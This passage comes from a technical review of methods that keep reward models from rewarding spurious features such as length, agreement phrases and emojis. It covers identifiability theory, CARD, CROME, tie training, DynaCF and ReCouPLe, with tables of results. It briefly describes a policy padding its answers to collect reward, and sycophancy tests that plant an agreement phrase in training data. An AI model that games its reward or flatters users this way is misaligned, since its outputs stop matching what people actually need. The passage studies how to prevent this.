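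The adversary could also help in a way that the argument about the loss minimum leaves out. It is a single linear layer, so it learns the easiest cues first, and a fixed opening phrase is a very easy cue. The reversed gradient reaches the language model as well as the encoder, and may weaken those cues in $h$ before the reward head comes to depend on them. This would fit the rise in length sensitivity without the adversary. However, the Bradley-Terry loss has 20 times the adversary's weight and favours keeping any cue that predicts the label. Any such weakening would also depend on how easy a cue is to read, not on whether it is spurious, so an obvious sign of quality would be equally at risk.

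Yang and colleagues report tests of the score, but none that tries to predict length or the phrase directly from $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$. Such a test would need careful interpretation because the linear reward head uses only one direction of the 128-dimensional $z^c$, so length could be present there without affecting the score. The useful measurements would be whether length can be predicted from $z^{nc}$, how accurate a freshly trained adversary is, and how much the score changes when only length changes.

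### Many sparse factors instead of two parts

Bayesian non-negative reward modelling, a variant from February 2026, represents a response with sparse, non-negative factors instead of two large blocks. Sparsity means only a few factors are active for any one response, and non-negativity means one factor can't cancel another by taking the opposite sign. These constraints can make individual factors easier to interpret, so a person might recognise one that tracks length and remove it. But the constraints don't identify the spurious factors by themselves. A length factor that helps predict verdicts lowers the preference loss just as a correctness factor does, and a penalty on the number of active factors doesn't favour keeping correctness over length.

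## What the data must contain for the two parts to be told apart

Any method that splits an embedding needs information about which features people value and which only occur alongside those features. Preference pairs may not contain that information, because people could value different things and still produce exactly the same pairs.

### Two worlds with the same preference data

Suppose that in each pair one answer is longer and one answer, possibly the same one, cites a source. Suppose also that these two features are the reward model's only inputs.

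In the first world, length is only correlated with quality. One answer in each pair is factually correct, and annotators check the facts and always choose it. The correct answer is the longer one in 85% of pairs and has the citation in 75%. Given which answer is correct, length and citation are independent. In the second world, annotators value length and citations for their own sake and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with length worth 1.73 points and a citation worth 1.10. The longer answer also has the citation in 67.5% of pairs.

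| Kind of pair | Share of pairs, first world | Share of pairs, second world | Annotators choose the longer answer, first world | Annotators choose the longer answer, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer has the citation | 67.5% | 67.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| The shorter answer has the citation | 32.5% | 32.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Every possible dataset has the same probability in both worlds, so no training loss can select the correct reward model in each. An information bottleneck or an adversary may change which reward model training produces, but it makes the same change in both worlds. A standard reward model would learn to give about 1.73 points to the longer answer. That is correct in the second world, but in the first, a policy could collect those points by padding its answers without getting more facts right.

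The probabilities come from a classification example in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which this reference adapts to preference pairs. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, when data from several environments have been pooled, one can always construct a different process that generates the same inputs and labels but in which some of the formerly spurious features are the ones that matter.

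A test of this used two datasets of coloured digits. In the first, the label depended on the digit's shape and was only correlated with its colour. In the second, the roles were reversed. A method called EIIL, which guesses the environments from the errors of a first, biased model, reached 67.2% test accuracy on the first dataset and 17.8% on the second. It had a built-in tendency to treat shape as the feature that matters, which helped only on the first dataset. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best predictor in every environment, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. Unlike EIIL, it was given the true environment of each image. In the first dataset, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agreed 75% of the time in both, a contrast that is hidden when the data are pooled.

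Editing the answers would also separate the two worlds. If the shorter answer in a pair has the citation and we pad it until it is the longer one, annotators in the first world still choose the unpadded answer 65.4% of the time, because the facts have not changed. In the second world, that rate falls to 5.6%. Methods that train on edited responses rely on this kind of difference.

A real reward model takes the whole text as input, not just two features. If it could check facts as well as the annotators do, it could tell the first two worlds apart, because the correct answer always wins in the first. But even a perfect model could not distinguish the second world from a third. In the third, annotators also choose longer answers for their length, but the developers want the labels to express correctness and regard this preference as a bias. The annotators' verdicts in the second and third worlds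 are identical for every pair of texts, even after padding.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Suppose the person recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time looks as if it succeeds 55% of the time, and the person's choices have the same distribution as those of an unbiased person whose option succeeds 55% of the time. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose confirmation bias by forcing an option to fail repeatedly, because a biased person keeps choosing it when an unbiased person would give it up. The same test can fail when the misperception is fixed regardless of what the person already believes. So even experiments on the annotators may not show whether they hold a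 value or have a bias.

### What the text alone can reveal

The text itself might still help if the factors behind it vary independently and a model can find them without labels. Finding them this way is the problem of nonlinear independent component analysis, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it has no unique solution in general.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) explain the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*. For any set of observed variables, it replaces the first by its percentile, the second by its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and so on. Each new variable is uniformly distributed whatever the values of the earlier ones, so all of them are independent. But the first new variable is only a rescaled version of the first observed variable, and any observed variable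 can be put first. If independence were enough to identify the true underlying factors, any observed variable would therefore count as one, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call absurd.

If quality $q$ and length $\ell$ from the earlier worked example have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, they can be split into independent factors in two ways (the calculation is this reference's own). Starting with length gives $\ell$ and $q-0.6\,\ell$, while starting with quality gives $q$ and $\ell-0.6\,q$. Both pairs contain all the information in $q$ and $\ell$, and independence gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even though only the second pair has quality as a separate factor.

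The second well-known result applies when the true factors are independent. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that two or more such factors can always be recombined in infinitely many ways that make each new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A method that sees only the data therefore can't tell the original factors from the recombined ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors.

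Neither result makes disentanglement impossible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. But the model's tendencies have to match the data, as EIIL's did on only one of the two digit datasets. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure that would help. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) notes that content and style are often not independent in natural language, and instead relies on style affecting few words, as a change of tense does. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that small changes in content and small changes in style move the data in perpendicular directions, and tests this mainly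 on images.

The other approach is to use data in which each point comes with an observed variable, such as the time of a recording, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. The recovered factors must then be independent at every value of that variable, not just overall, which rules out many of the false solutions. CausalRM uses neither such a variable nor a division into environments, so any success it has at isolating spurious features must come from the inductive biases of its network and training.

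### Theorem 1: a surrogate for the spurious feature

Ng and colleagues apply this idea to reward models in two theorems. The first assumes that the developer has a surrogate $S$ for the spurious feature, such as a word count or the presence of a phrase. The text is $T=g(Z)$, where $g$ is an invertible function of the latent variables $Z$. These divide into $Z_C$, the largest group of latent variables independent of the surrogate, and $Z_S$, the rest. The aim is to learn a vector $\hat Z_C$ that is an invertible function of $Z_C$, so that it contains exactly the information in $Z_C$. The individual variables in $Z_C$ may be mixed together in $\hat Z_C$, but this does not harm a reward model that uses all of them.

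The main assumption, A1, is that the surrogate $S$ has a rich enough influence on the spurious latents $Z_S$. Any event that has positive probability and depends at least partly on $Z_S$ must differ in probability between at least two values of $S$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model reproduces the joint distribution of text and surrogate, and its $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $S$. Then the probability that $\hat Z_C$ falls in any given region is the same at every value of $S$. Each region corresponds to the set of true latent values that map into it. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on $Z_S$, then for some region this set would also depend on $Z_S$, and by A1 its probability would change with $S$, which is a contradiction. So $\hat Z_C$ can depend only on $Z_C$. It also keeps all the information in $Z_C$, because the mapping between the true and learned latent variables is invertible.

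Ng and colleagues adapted the argument from *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023). That paper assumed independent latent variables and needed $2n_S+1$ values of the surrogate for $n_S$ spurious latents, or 21 values for ten. Ng and colleagues allow the latent variables to influence one another and state that two values are enough.

The claim about two values fails in a simple case. (This check and the other calculations about the two theorems are this reference's own.) Suppose there is one spurious latent, $Z_S$, which is independent of $Z_C$ and normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 at one value of the surrogate and 1 at the other. It falls between 0 and 1 with probability 34.1% in both cases, so A1 fails. The theorem's conclusion also fails. The quantity $(Z_S-\tfrac12)^2$ has the same distribution at both values, so $Z_C+(Z_S-\tfrac12)^2$ is independent of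 the surrogate. A model could use that sum as its $\hat Z_C$ and reproduce the data perfectly, but its score would still change with the spurious latent.

More values of the surrogate would rule out this particular sum. But when the spurious latents are continuous and the surrogate takes finitely many values, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some event always violates A1. The assumption can therefore hold only approximately, for the sorts of events that a trained network is likely to represent. The same difficulty arises outside reward models. Timilsina and colleagues call much the same assumption standard, and *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) also claims a result for as few as two domains.

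### Does text satisfy the first theorem?

The definition of $Z_C$ is a larger problem for reward models, because it treats any latent variable that depends on the surrogate as spurious, even if that variable is what people value. If better answers tend to be longer, quality depends on length and so belongs to $Z_S$. At best, $\hat Z_C$ then keeps the part of quality that is unrelated to length, which is $q-0.6\,\ell$ in the worked example. A reward model that uses this score picks the better answer in 79.5% of pairs, even if it measures quality and length without error. It also prefers the shorter of two equally good answers, as happened earlier when a penalty made a correct score uncorrelated with length.

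Theorem 1 therefore suits data in which length bias arises because annotators prefer long answers even though they are no better than short ones. It does not suit data in which the bias arises because length helps to predict quality, which Moya and colleagues call leakage.

In the causal graph that Ng and colleagues use, the surrogate affects the spurious latents, and their proof requires every combination of latent variables to be possible at every value of the surrogate. A word count meets neither condition because it is computed from the finished text. At a count of 100 words, the combinations that produce 200-word answers have probability zero. A randomly assigned instruction to write at a certain length would be a better surrogate. It would be independent of the writer's care and knowledge, and writers could still write more or less than instructed. But it would not help with content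 that appears only because a longer answer has room for it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that text is an invertible function of continuous latent variables. This can't be literally true of written words, because a continuous variable has far more values than there are finite strings of discrete symbols. The theorem might still describe embeddings reasonably well.

### Theorem 2: annotators who differ

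The second theorem replaces the surrogate with several annotators whose tastes partly overlap. Annotator $k$ gives a response the score

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Z_{A_k}$ contains only the latent variables that this annotator cares about, $W^{(k)}$ contains the annotator's weights on them, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. Ng and colleagues show that the latent variables shared by all annotators are identifiable as a group. A corollary adds two conditions under which that group is exactly $Z_C$.

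| Condition | In plain words | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Different expected scores produce different distributions of scores | Rarely; normally distributed noise satisfies it |
| A3 | The responses vary in every latent direction | The data never vary some feature separately from the others |
| A4 | The annotators' weights vary in every latent direction | There are fewer annotators than latent variables |
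| A5 | Annotators who care about the same features weigh them in varied proportions | A guideline fixes the proportions for everyone |
| Corollary, first condition | Every annotator cares about every causal feature | One annotator never checks whether code runs |
| Corollary, second condition | No spurious feature appeals to every annotator | Everyone likes longer answers |

The proof first shows that any representation that fits every annotator's scores is a linear re-encoding of the true latent variables. It then uses sparsity to rule out re-encodings that mix shared and unshared factors. Suppose there are three factors: correctness, length and flattery. Some annotators care about correctness and length, and others about correctness and flattery. A model that replaced correctness with the sum of correctness and length would still need only two features to fit the first group's scores. To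 fit the second group's scores, it would have to subtract length to recover correctness, so it would need three features instead of two. A limit on the number of features per annotator therefore excludes the mixture.

This step requires A5. If everyone in the first group gave correctness and length equal weight, a single feature, the sum of the two, would fit their scores, and the limit could favour the mixture.

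The proof assumes that the number of latent variables each annotator uses and the number they all share are known, but a developer would not know either. It also uses scores, whereas preference data contain verdicts. Extending the proof to verdicts seems feasible, because under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of a verdict depends on the difference between two such scores, but Ng and colleagues do not do so. The scores must also be linear. An annotator who likes detail only up to a point does not have a linear preference for length, so the model would need additional latent variables to represent that preference.

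Adding annotators makes one of the corollary's two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. It becomes less likely that all annotators share a spurious preference, but more likely that at least one ignores something important. A representation with 128 latent variables, the size of CausalRM's causal part, needs at least 128 annotators. If each independently had a 1% chance of ignoring a particular causal feature, there would be only a 28% chance that all 128 used it. If any of them ignored it, the feature would fall outside the shared group, and the reward model would lose it.

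Adding annotators doesn't help if they all share a spurious taste, which Ng and colleagues acknowledge would be indistinguishable from a true causal factor. This is the same situation as the third world, with a whole population of annotators who like length. A shared taste for length seems especially likely because annotators often work from the same guidelines and all have limited time to check what they read. Theorem 2 uses disagreement to identify what is spurious, so it should work better for idiosyncratic preferences, such as a liking for emojis, than for common human weaknesses.

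### CARD: learning the split before the reward

Ng and colleagues turned the first theorem into a method called CARD, short for causal reward disentanglement, which trains in two stages. The first stage uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a noisy vector and then tries to reconstruct the text from it. BERT, a small pre-trained language model, reads the prompt and response, and two further small networks produce means and variances for $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$. Another network passes the latent variables to GPT-2, an early text generator, which writes the text out again. The loss is

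$$-\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(T\mid \hat Z)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid S)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C,S)$$

with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=3$. The first term is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a prior distribution $p$ that depends on the surrogate. InfoRM and CausalRM compare their vectors with a fixed standard normal distribution, but CARD learns its prior with normalising flows, which are invertible functions that turn simple noise into a flexible distribution. The flows generate the latent variables in a fixed order, with the bias-free ones first, and each variable may depend on those before it. Only the distributions of the spurious latents can change with $S$, and this is how the assumed causal structure enters the model.

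The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measures both linear and nonlinear dependence between $\hat Z_C$ and the surrogate. In theory, the first two terms are enough given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but Ng and colleagues found that the HSIC term helps when data are limited.

In the second stage, a small network with 128 hidden units computes a score from $\hat Z_C$ and learns from preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. In CausalRM, training can move information about length into the bias-free part because length predicts verdicts. That can't happen here because the first stage doesn't use verdicts. But the first stage also doesn't favour information about quality. The latent variables keep whatever helps GPT-2 reproduce the words, and a single wrong digit in a calculation matters little for that.

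### How CARD performs

All the experiments give CARD a surrogate, so they do not test Theorem 2. The first uses synthetic data, for which the true latent variables are known. Ng and colleagues generated 20,000 examples for each of two surrogate values and measured how well $Z_C$ and $\hat Z_C$ predict each other. The average $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.83. They attribute the shortfall from 1 to finite data and imperfect optimisation. The gap in the two-value claim could also contribute, since the surrogate had only two values here. They report no comparison with an autoencoder that lacks the surrogate, so it is unclear how much of the 0.83 depends on the surrogate.

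The second experiment resembles the sycophancy test of Wang and colleagues, except that the user sometimes suggests a wrong answer. For training, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses when the user was correct and to 20% of rejected responses when the user was mistaken. The phrase always appears on a response that agrees with the user, which makes this a more realistic test of sycophancy. At test time, they varied the association between the phrase and correctness and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

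The third experiment adapts the same researchers' test on shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews go with mentions of colour and negative ones with mentions of size. At test time, the association ranges from complete to completely reversed. The table shows the lowest accuracy in each experiment. CRM, Wang and colleagues' method, uses the penalty strength that gave it the best results.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Concepts in reviews |
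|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Standard, on BERT embeddings | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, on BERT embeddings | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is the most robust of these models, although accuracies of 63% and 60% are low for a choice between two responses. In the sycophancy test, it stayed within 5 points of the accuracy of a reward model trained without the phrase, so that model can't have scored much above 68% on the hardest test set. The language models are so small that the experiments show little about reward models that judge answers well.

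Theorem 1 doesn't explain either result. In the sycophancy data, if correct and mistaken users are equally common, 80% of training responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on the surrogate, so the theorem's definition puts correctness in the spurious part. CARD may do well because its independence requirement is not fully met in practice and some information about correctness stays in $\hat Z_C$.

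In the review data, independence from the surrogate doesn't rule out the shortcut. Suppose a reward model prefers "positive" whenever a review mentions colour and "negative" whenever it mentions size. Each review appears once with each response, so every review gets one high score and one low score, whichever concept it mentions. The scores are therefore independent of the concept, even though they depend entirely on the shortcut. If the training data always pair each sentiment with one concept, the verdicts can't be used to tell the shortcut from a real judgement of sentiment either, as in the two worlds.

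Something other than the guarantee must then account for CARD's result on the reviews. In an ablation, Ng and colleagues trained one reward model on $\hat Z_C$, one on $\hat Z_S$ and one on both together. With both, the lowest accuracy was 55%, 24 points above the standard model, and discarding the spurious part added only 5 more. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from replacing BERT's embeddings with the autoencoder's latent variables, perhaps because compression made the shortcut harder to extract. Discarding the spurious part had a clearer effect on the measure of how far a concept shifts the predictions, which fell from 0.42 with both parts to 0.15 with $\hat Z_C$ alone. But random scores do even better on that measure, so some of the reduction may reflect a weaker ability to recognise sentiment.

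## Altered responses, ties and written reasons as extra training signals

CARD needs a surrogate for the spurious feature. Other methods instead use extra training data: answers altered in a known way, pairs of equally good answers, or written reasons for a verdict. Such data can distinguish cases that look identical in ordinary preference pairs, such as the two worlds in which annotators choose longer answers for different reasons. But each kind of data helps only if it leaves certain things unchanged, which is often hard to guarantee.

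### Improving or degrading one quality

RRM, a method from 2024, creates new training pairs by mixing answers across prompts. It labels an answer to the current prompt as better than an answer to a different one, and labels two answers to a different prompt as a tie. An answer paired with a new prompt keeps its length and formatting but is usually no longer relevant, so a reward model that relies on length gets many of the new pairs wrong. Training on these pairs helps the model recognize relevance but does little to help it judge which of two relevant answers is correct.

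In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make finer comparisons with a method called CROME. They prompt Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as factuality and relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to change one of these qualities and as little else as possible. It improves weak answers and degrades strong ones. Each new training pair contains the original and the rewrite, with the better version marked as preferred.

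A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs could teach the reward model to reward length. To counter this, CROME also places the two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Suppose a clear answer about vaccines is 40 words longer than an unclear one. Under a question about train fares, neither answer is useful, so training pulls their scores together and shrinks any fixed bonus for the extra words. But CROME's ties can't rule out a reward model that rewards length only in relevant answers, because such a model would fit both the original pair and the tie.

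The theory behind CROME doesn't cover this case either. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that a rewrite changes one causal quality and leaves the others fixed, and that spurious features don't change when causal ones do. But changing a response's clarity also changes its length, which is part of the reason CROME needs ties.

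Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs in four categories. The table gives the accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| RewardBench category | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
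| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
| Chat-Hard | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

CROME's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety scores. A second design, which takes both answers as input together and predicts the verdict directly, benefits more. Its average rises from 81.22% with standard training to 82.54% with RRM and 87.84% with CROME. CROME has a higher average than RRM in all six comparisons, which cover three base models and both designs, but a lower Chat-Hard score in three of them.

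Some of the gain may come from what Gemini has learned about what makes an answer safe or correct. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the extra data, CROME's lead over RRM in the second design fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than transfer what the larger model has learned. But Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the reward model, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

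CROME also beat the other models on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench, which alters text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, which uses the original text, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of CROME's lead on the altered text already existed on the original. When CROME and RRM each chose the best of 32 answers to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%.

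Leaving out the ties made CROME less robust. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best kind of tie came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. This makes sense because reWordBench tests whether a model ignores changes of wording in answers that are still relevant.

CROME needs a list of causal features, though not of spurious ones. A language model supplies that list, so what counts as quality depends on the model and its prompt. If the model lists thoroughness, for example, CROME may produce many pairs in which the longer answer is preferred.

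### What training on a tie does

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data as ordinary preference pairs, without changing the loss function. In each tie, both answers address the prompt and are equally good, but they differ in spurious features. The researchers either pick the winner at random or include the pair twice with opposite verdicts.

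Random verdicts may seem to carry no information, but they push the two scores together. Let $d$ be the difference in spurious features between the answers, and let $m=\beta\,\theta_s\cdot d$ be the difference in score that it produces. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues average the loss over both verdicts and derive its gradient with respect to the spurious weights:

$$\ell=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad \nabla_{\theta_s}\ell=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac m2\big)\,d$$

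Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score per token, $\beta=1$, and two equally good answers differ in length by 100 tokens. The longer one scores 1 point higher, so the model gives it a 73% chance of winning. A verdict for the longer answer pushes the margin up with a force of 0.27. A verdict for the shorter one pushes it down harder, with a force of 0.73, because the model gave that verdict a lower probability. The average push is 0.23 downwards, or $\tfrac12\tanh(\tfrac12)$, and it reaches zero only when the two answers have the same score. The weight on quality gets no push, because the answers do not differ in quality.

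In the equation for the learned weights, such ties increase the spread of the spurious differences without adding to the mean bias or to leakage. A given spurious weight therefore raises the loss more. This works for features nobody has named, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

Ties improved results in the two experiments that had shown the limits of more data. The small neural network's accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the 32,000 training pairs. In the hotel task, Thornley and colleagues added 30% ties and compared ties that differed greatly in the irrelevant details with ties that differed little.

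| Training data | Correlation holds | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so the 10-point gap under reversal must come from what the ties contain. With high-contrast ties, accuracy is also higher when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent. The two test sets probably differ in difficulty, since a model that had stopped using the details should do about equally well on both.

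How developers obtain the ties also matters. The next table extends the earlier worked example, in which the model measures quality with an error. The table uses Moya and colleagues' linear equation and is not from a published study. Ties make up 30% of the data, and tied answers differ in length as much as answers in ordinary pairs do. In one case, the tied answers come from two writers, so the model makes a separate error on each and measures a difference in quality where there is none. In the other case, one answer is a copy of the other, edited to change its length but not its content, so the errors cancel.

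| Training data | Weight on length relative to quality | Accuracy as in training | Accuracy after the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.47 | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| Ties from separate writers | 0.40 | 82.2% | 74.6% |
| Ties made by editing | 0.28 | 82.0% | 76.8% |

Ties from separate writers also lower the weight on measured quality, because the model's measure of quality does not predict random verdicts. Even if nearly all the data were such ties, the relative weight on length would fall only to 0.30, whereas with edited ties it would approach zero. Edited ties are therefore better in principle, provided the edit does not change quality.

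A commenter on the article by Thornley and colleagues pointed out that judging two answers to be equally good is also difficult. Thornley and colleagues replied that ties based on careful judgement should still reduce a model's reliance on whatever impresses a hasty judge. They also advise against asking annotators to pick the slightly better of two near-equal answers, because spurious features are especially likely to sway a judge when the difference in quality is small.

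Adding ties to ordinary preference training can also reduce performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two versions of Direct Preference Optimization that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, tied pairs reduced the performance of the standard method but not of these versions. Ties did not reduce performance in the hotel task, but that task is much simpler than translation.

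### Choosing the most useful ties

The effect of a tie depends on both the score margin and the size of the spurious difference. In the example with 0.01 points per token, a tie whose answers differ by 10 tokens instead of 100 has one tenth the margin and one tenth the length difference, so its effect on the weight is about 90 times smaller. Training on every available tie therefore uses much of its compute on pairs that barely change the weight.

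Moya and colleagues derive an estimate of how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features once training has readjusted the other weights. The estimate can be negative, since a tie that corrects one spurious weight may worsen another. Computing it requires a gradient for every tie and the curvature of the training loss, which take a lot of computation for a language model. Their margin rule needs less computation. It uses a model trained on the ordinary pairs to score both answers in every tie, then keeps the ties with the largest score differences in either direction.

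If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs, the margin rule is the best on average among rules that use only the margins. A tie's expected benefit is then proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows with the size of the margin, though two ties with equal margins can still differ in benefit.

Moya and colleagues trained new models on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. For the hotel task, they created each tie by replacing seven irrelevant details in the better hotel's profile. With 500 ties, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% with the margin rule and 74.6% with ties chosen at random. In the second task's pairs, the safe response always wins and usually has more emojis. They created ties for this task by deleting the safe response's emojis. Accuracy under reversal was 68.4% with the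 margin rule and 59.3% with random ties. The advantage disappears as the number of selected ties approaches the full set, because both methods then use the same ties.

Selecting pairs with a large margin works only if the two answers are equally good. If a rewrite has introduced a factual error, a sound reward model will also give the pair a large margin. The rule would then be especially likely to select that pair, and training would teach the model to ignore the error. This problem could not arise in the hotel and emoji tasks, where a program changed only details that did not affect quality. Moya and colleagues note that natural preference data would need edits that reliably preserve quality.

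### Using edits to decide which pairs to trust

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) edits preferred responses but never trains on the edited versions. Simple rules change the surface of the preferred response, such as its formatting, wordiness or stock phrases, and automatic checks discard edits that differ too much from the original. For mathematics and code, the checks also require details such as numbers to stay the same. The current reward model then scores the edited response against the original rejected one.

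DynaCF gives the original pair less weight if the edit changes the margin a lot. The sensitivity $s$ is the average absolute change in margin, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. DynaCF multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by $\max(0.1,\,1-s)$. For example, if removing the formatting cuts the margin from 1.2 to 0.7, $s$ is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much.

Liu and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. With Qwen3-4B, overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. Accuracy on its hardest level rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 50.0%, which is no better than chance. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hardest level rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The gain on a newer benchmark, RewardBench2, was 2.6 points for the smaller model but only 0.1 for the larger one.

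The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them once before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below that of the standard model. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which surface features predict the verdict, so its sensitivities are of little use for identifying the pairs that will mislead it later.

Down-weighting a pair also corrects less than adding a tie does. The edited answer never enters the loss, so the model isn't directly trained to score it like the original. If every pair favoured formatted answers to the same degree, all the weights would fall together, and the model would learn much the same thing more slowly. DynaCF can help when other pairs show what people prefer without that cue. It also tests edits only on preferred responses, so it can miss a rejected response whose style misleadingly raises or lowers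 its score.

### Written reasons for a verdict

Asking annotators why they preferred an answer shows more directly which feature mattered. In the two worlds, reasons such as "it gets the facts right" and "it is longer" would distinguish pairs that otherwise look the same. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, test this idea on simulated robots with their method, ReCouPLe.

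A trainable network turns a recorded movement into a vector $\phi$. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the product $\phi\cdot\theta$. For each preference pair, ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

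A Bradley-Terry loss trains the part of the reward along the reason, $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$, to account for the verdict alone. In the stricter variant, a second loss makes the remaining reward, $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$, equal for the two movements. A looser variant only requires the difference in $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ between the movements to exceed the difference in $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. A final term keeps $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ from making up the whole reward.

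In the main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the written reason was always that the cube was larger. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table gives accuracy after the swap for models that learned from camera images. All rows except the first show models trained on all four tasks together.

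| Reward model | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, one task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| No reasons, tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from training on several tasks, which breaks the overall link between colour and size. Adding reasons improves the results further, as does adding the projection. The results are more mixed when the model receives numerical measurements of the scene instead of images. In the four-task setting, the strict variant improves picking from 70.7% to 77.3% but lowers pulling from 90.7% to 86.0%.

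The direction of the reason has no fixed meaning, because the network that produces $\phi$ is trainable. If the larger cube were always red, the network could place colour along the direction of "the cube is larger" and still fit every verdict. Using the same reason in tasks with opposite colours makes this harder but not impossible, because the network takes the movement as input and could learn to respond to red when picking and blue when placing. Hwang and colleagues report no version of ReCouPLe trained on a single task, so it isn't clear how much a reason helps without that variety.

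In another test, background colour was the spurious feature and the reasons varied from pair to pair. After the colours were swapped, the loose variant reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons. The strict variant did somewhat worse, probably because the movements differed in more ways than the stated reason. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs was often enough. In the numerical version of the cube task, accuracy on picking was 78.3% with a quarter of the reasons and 82.0% with all of them.

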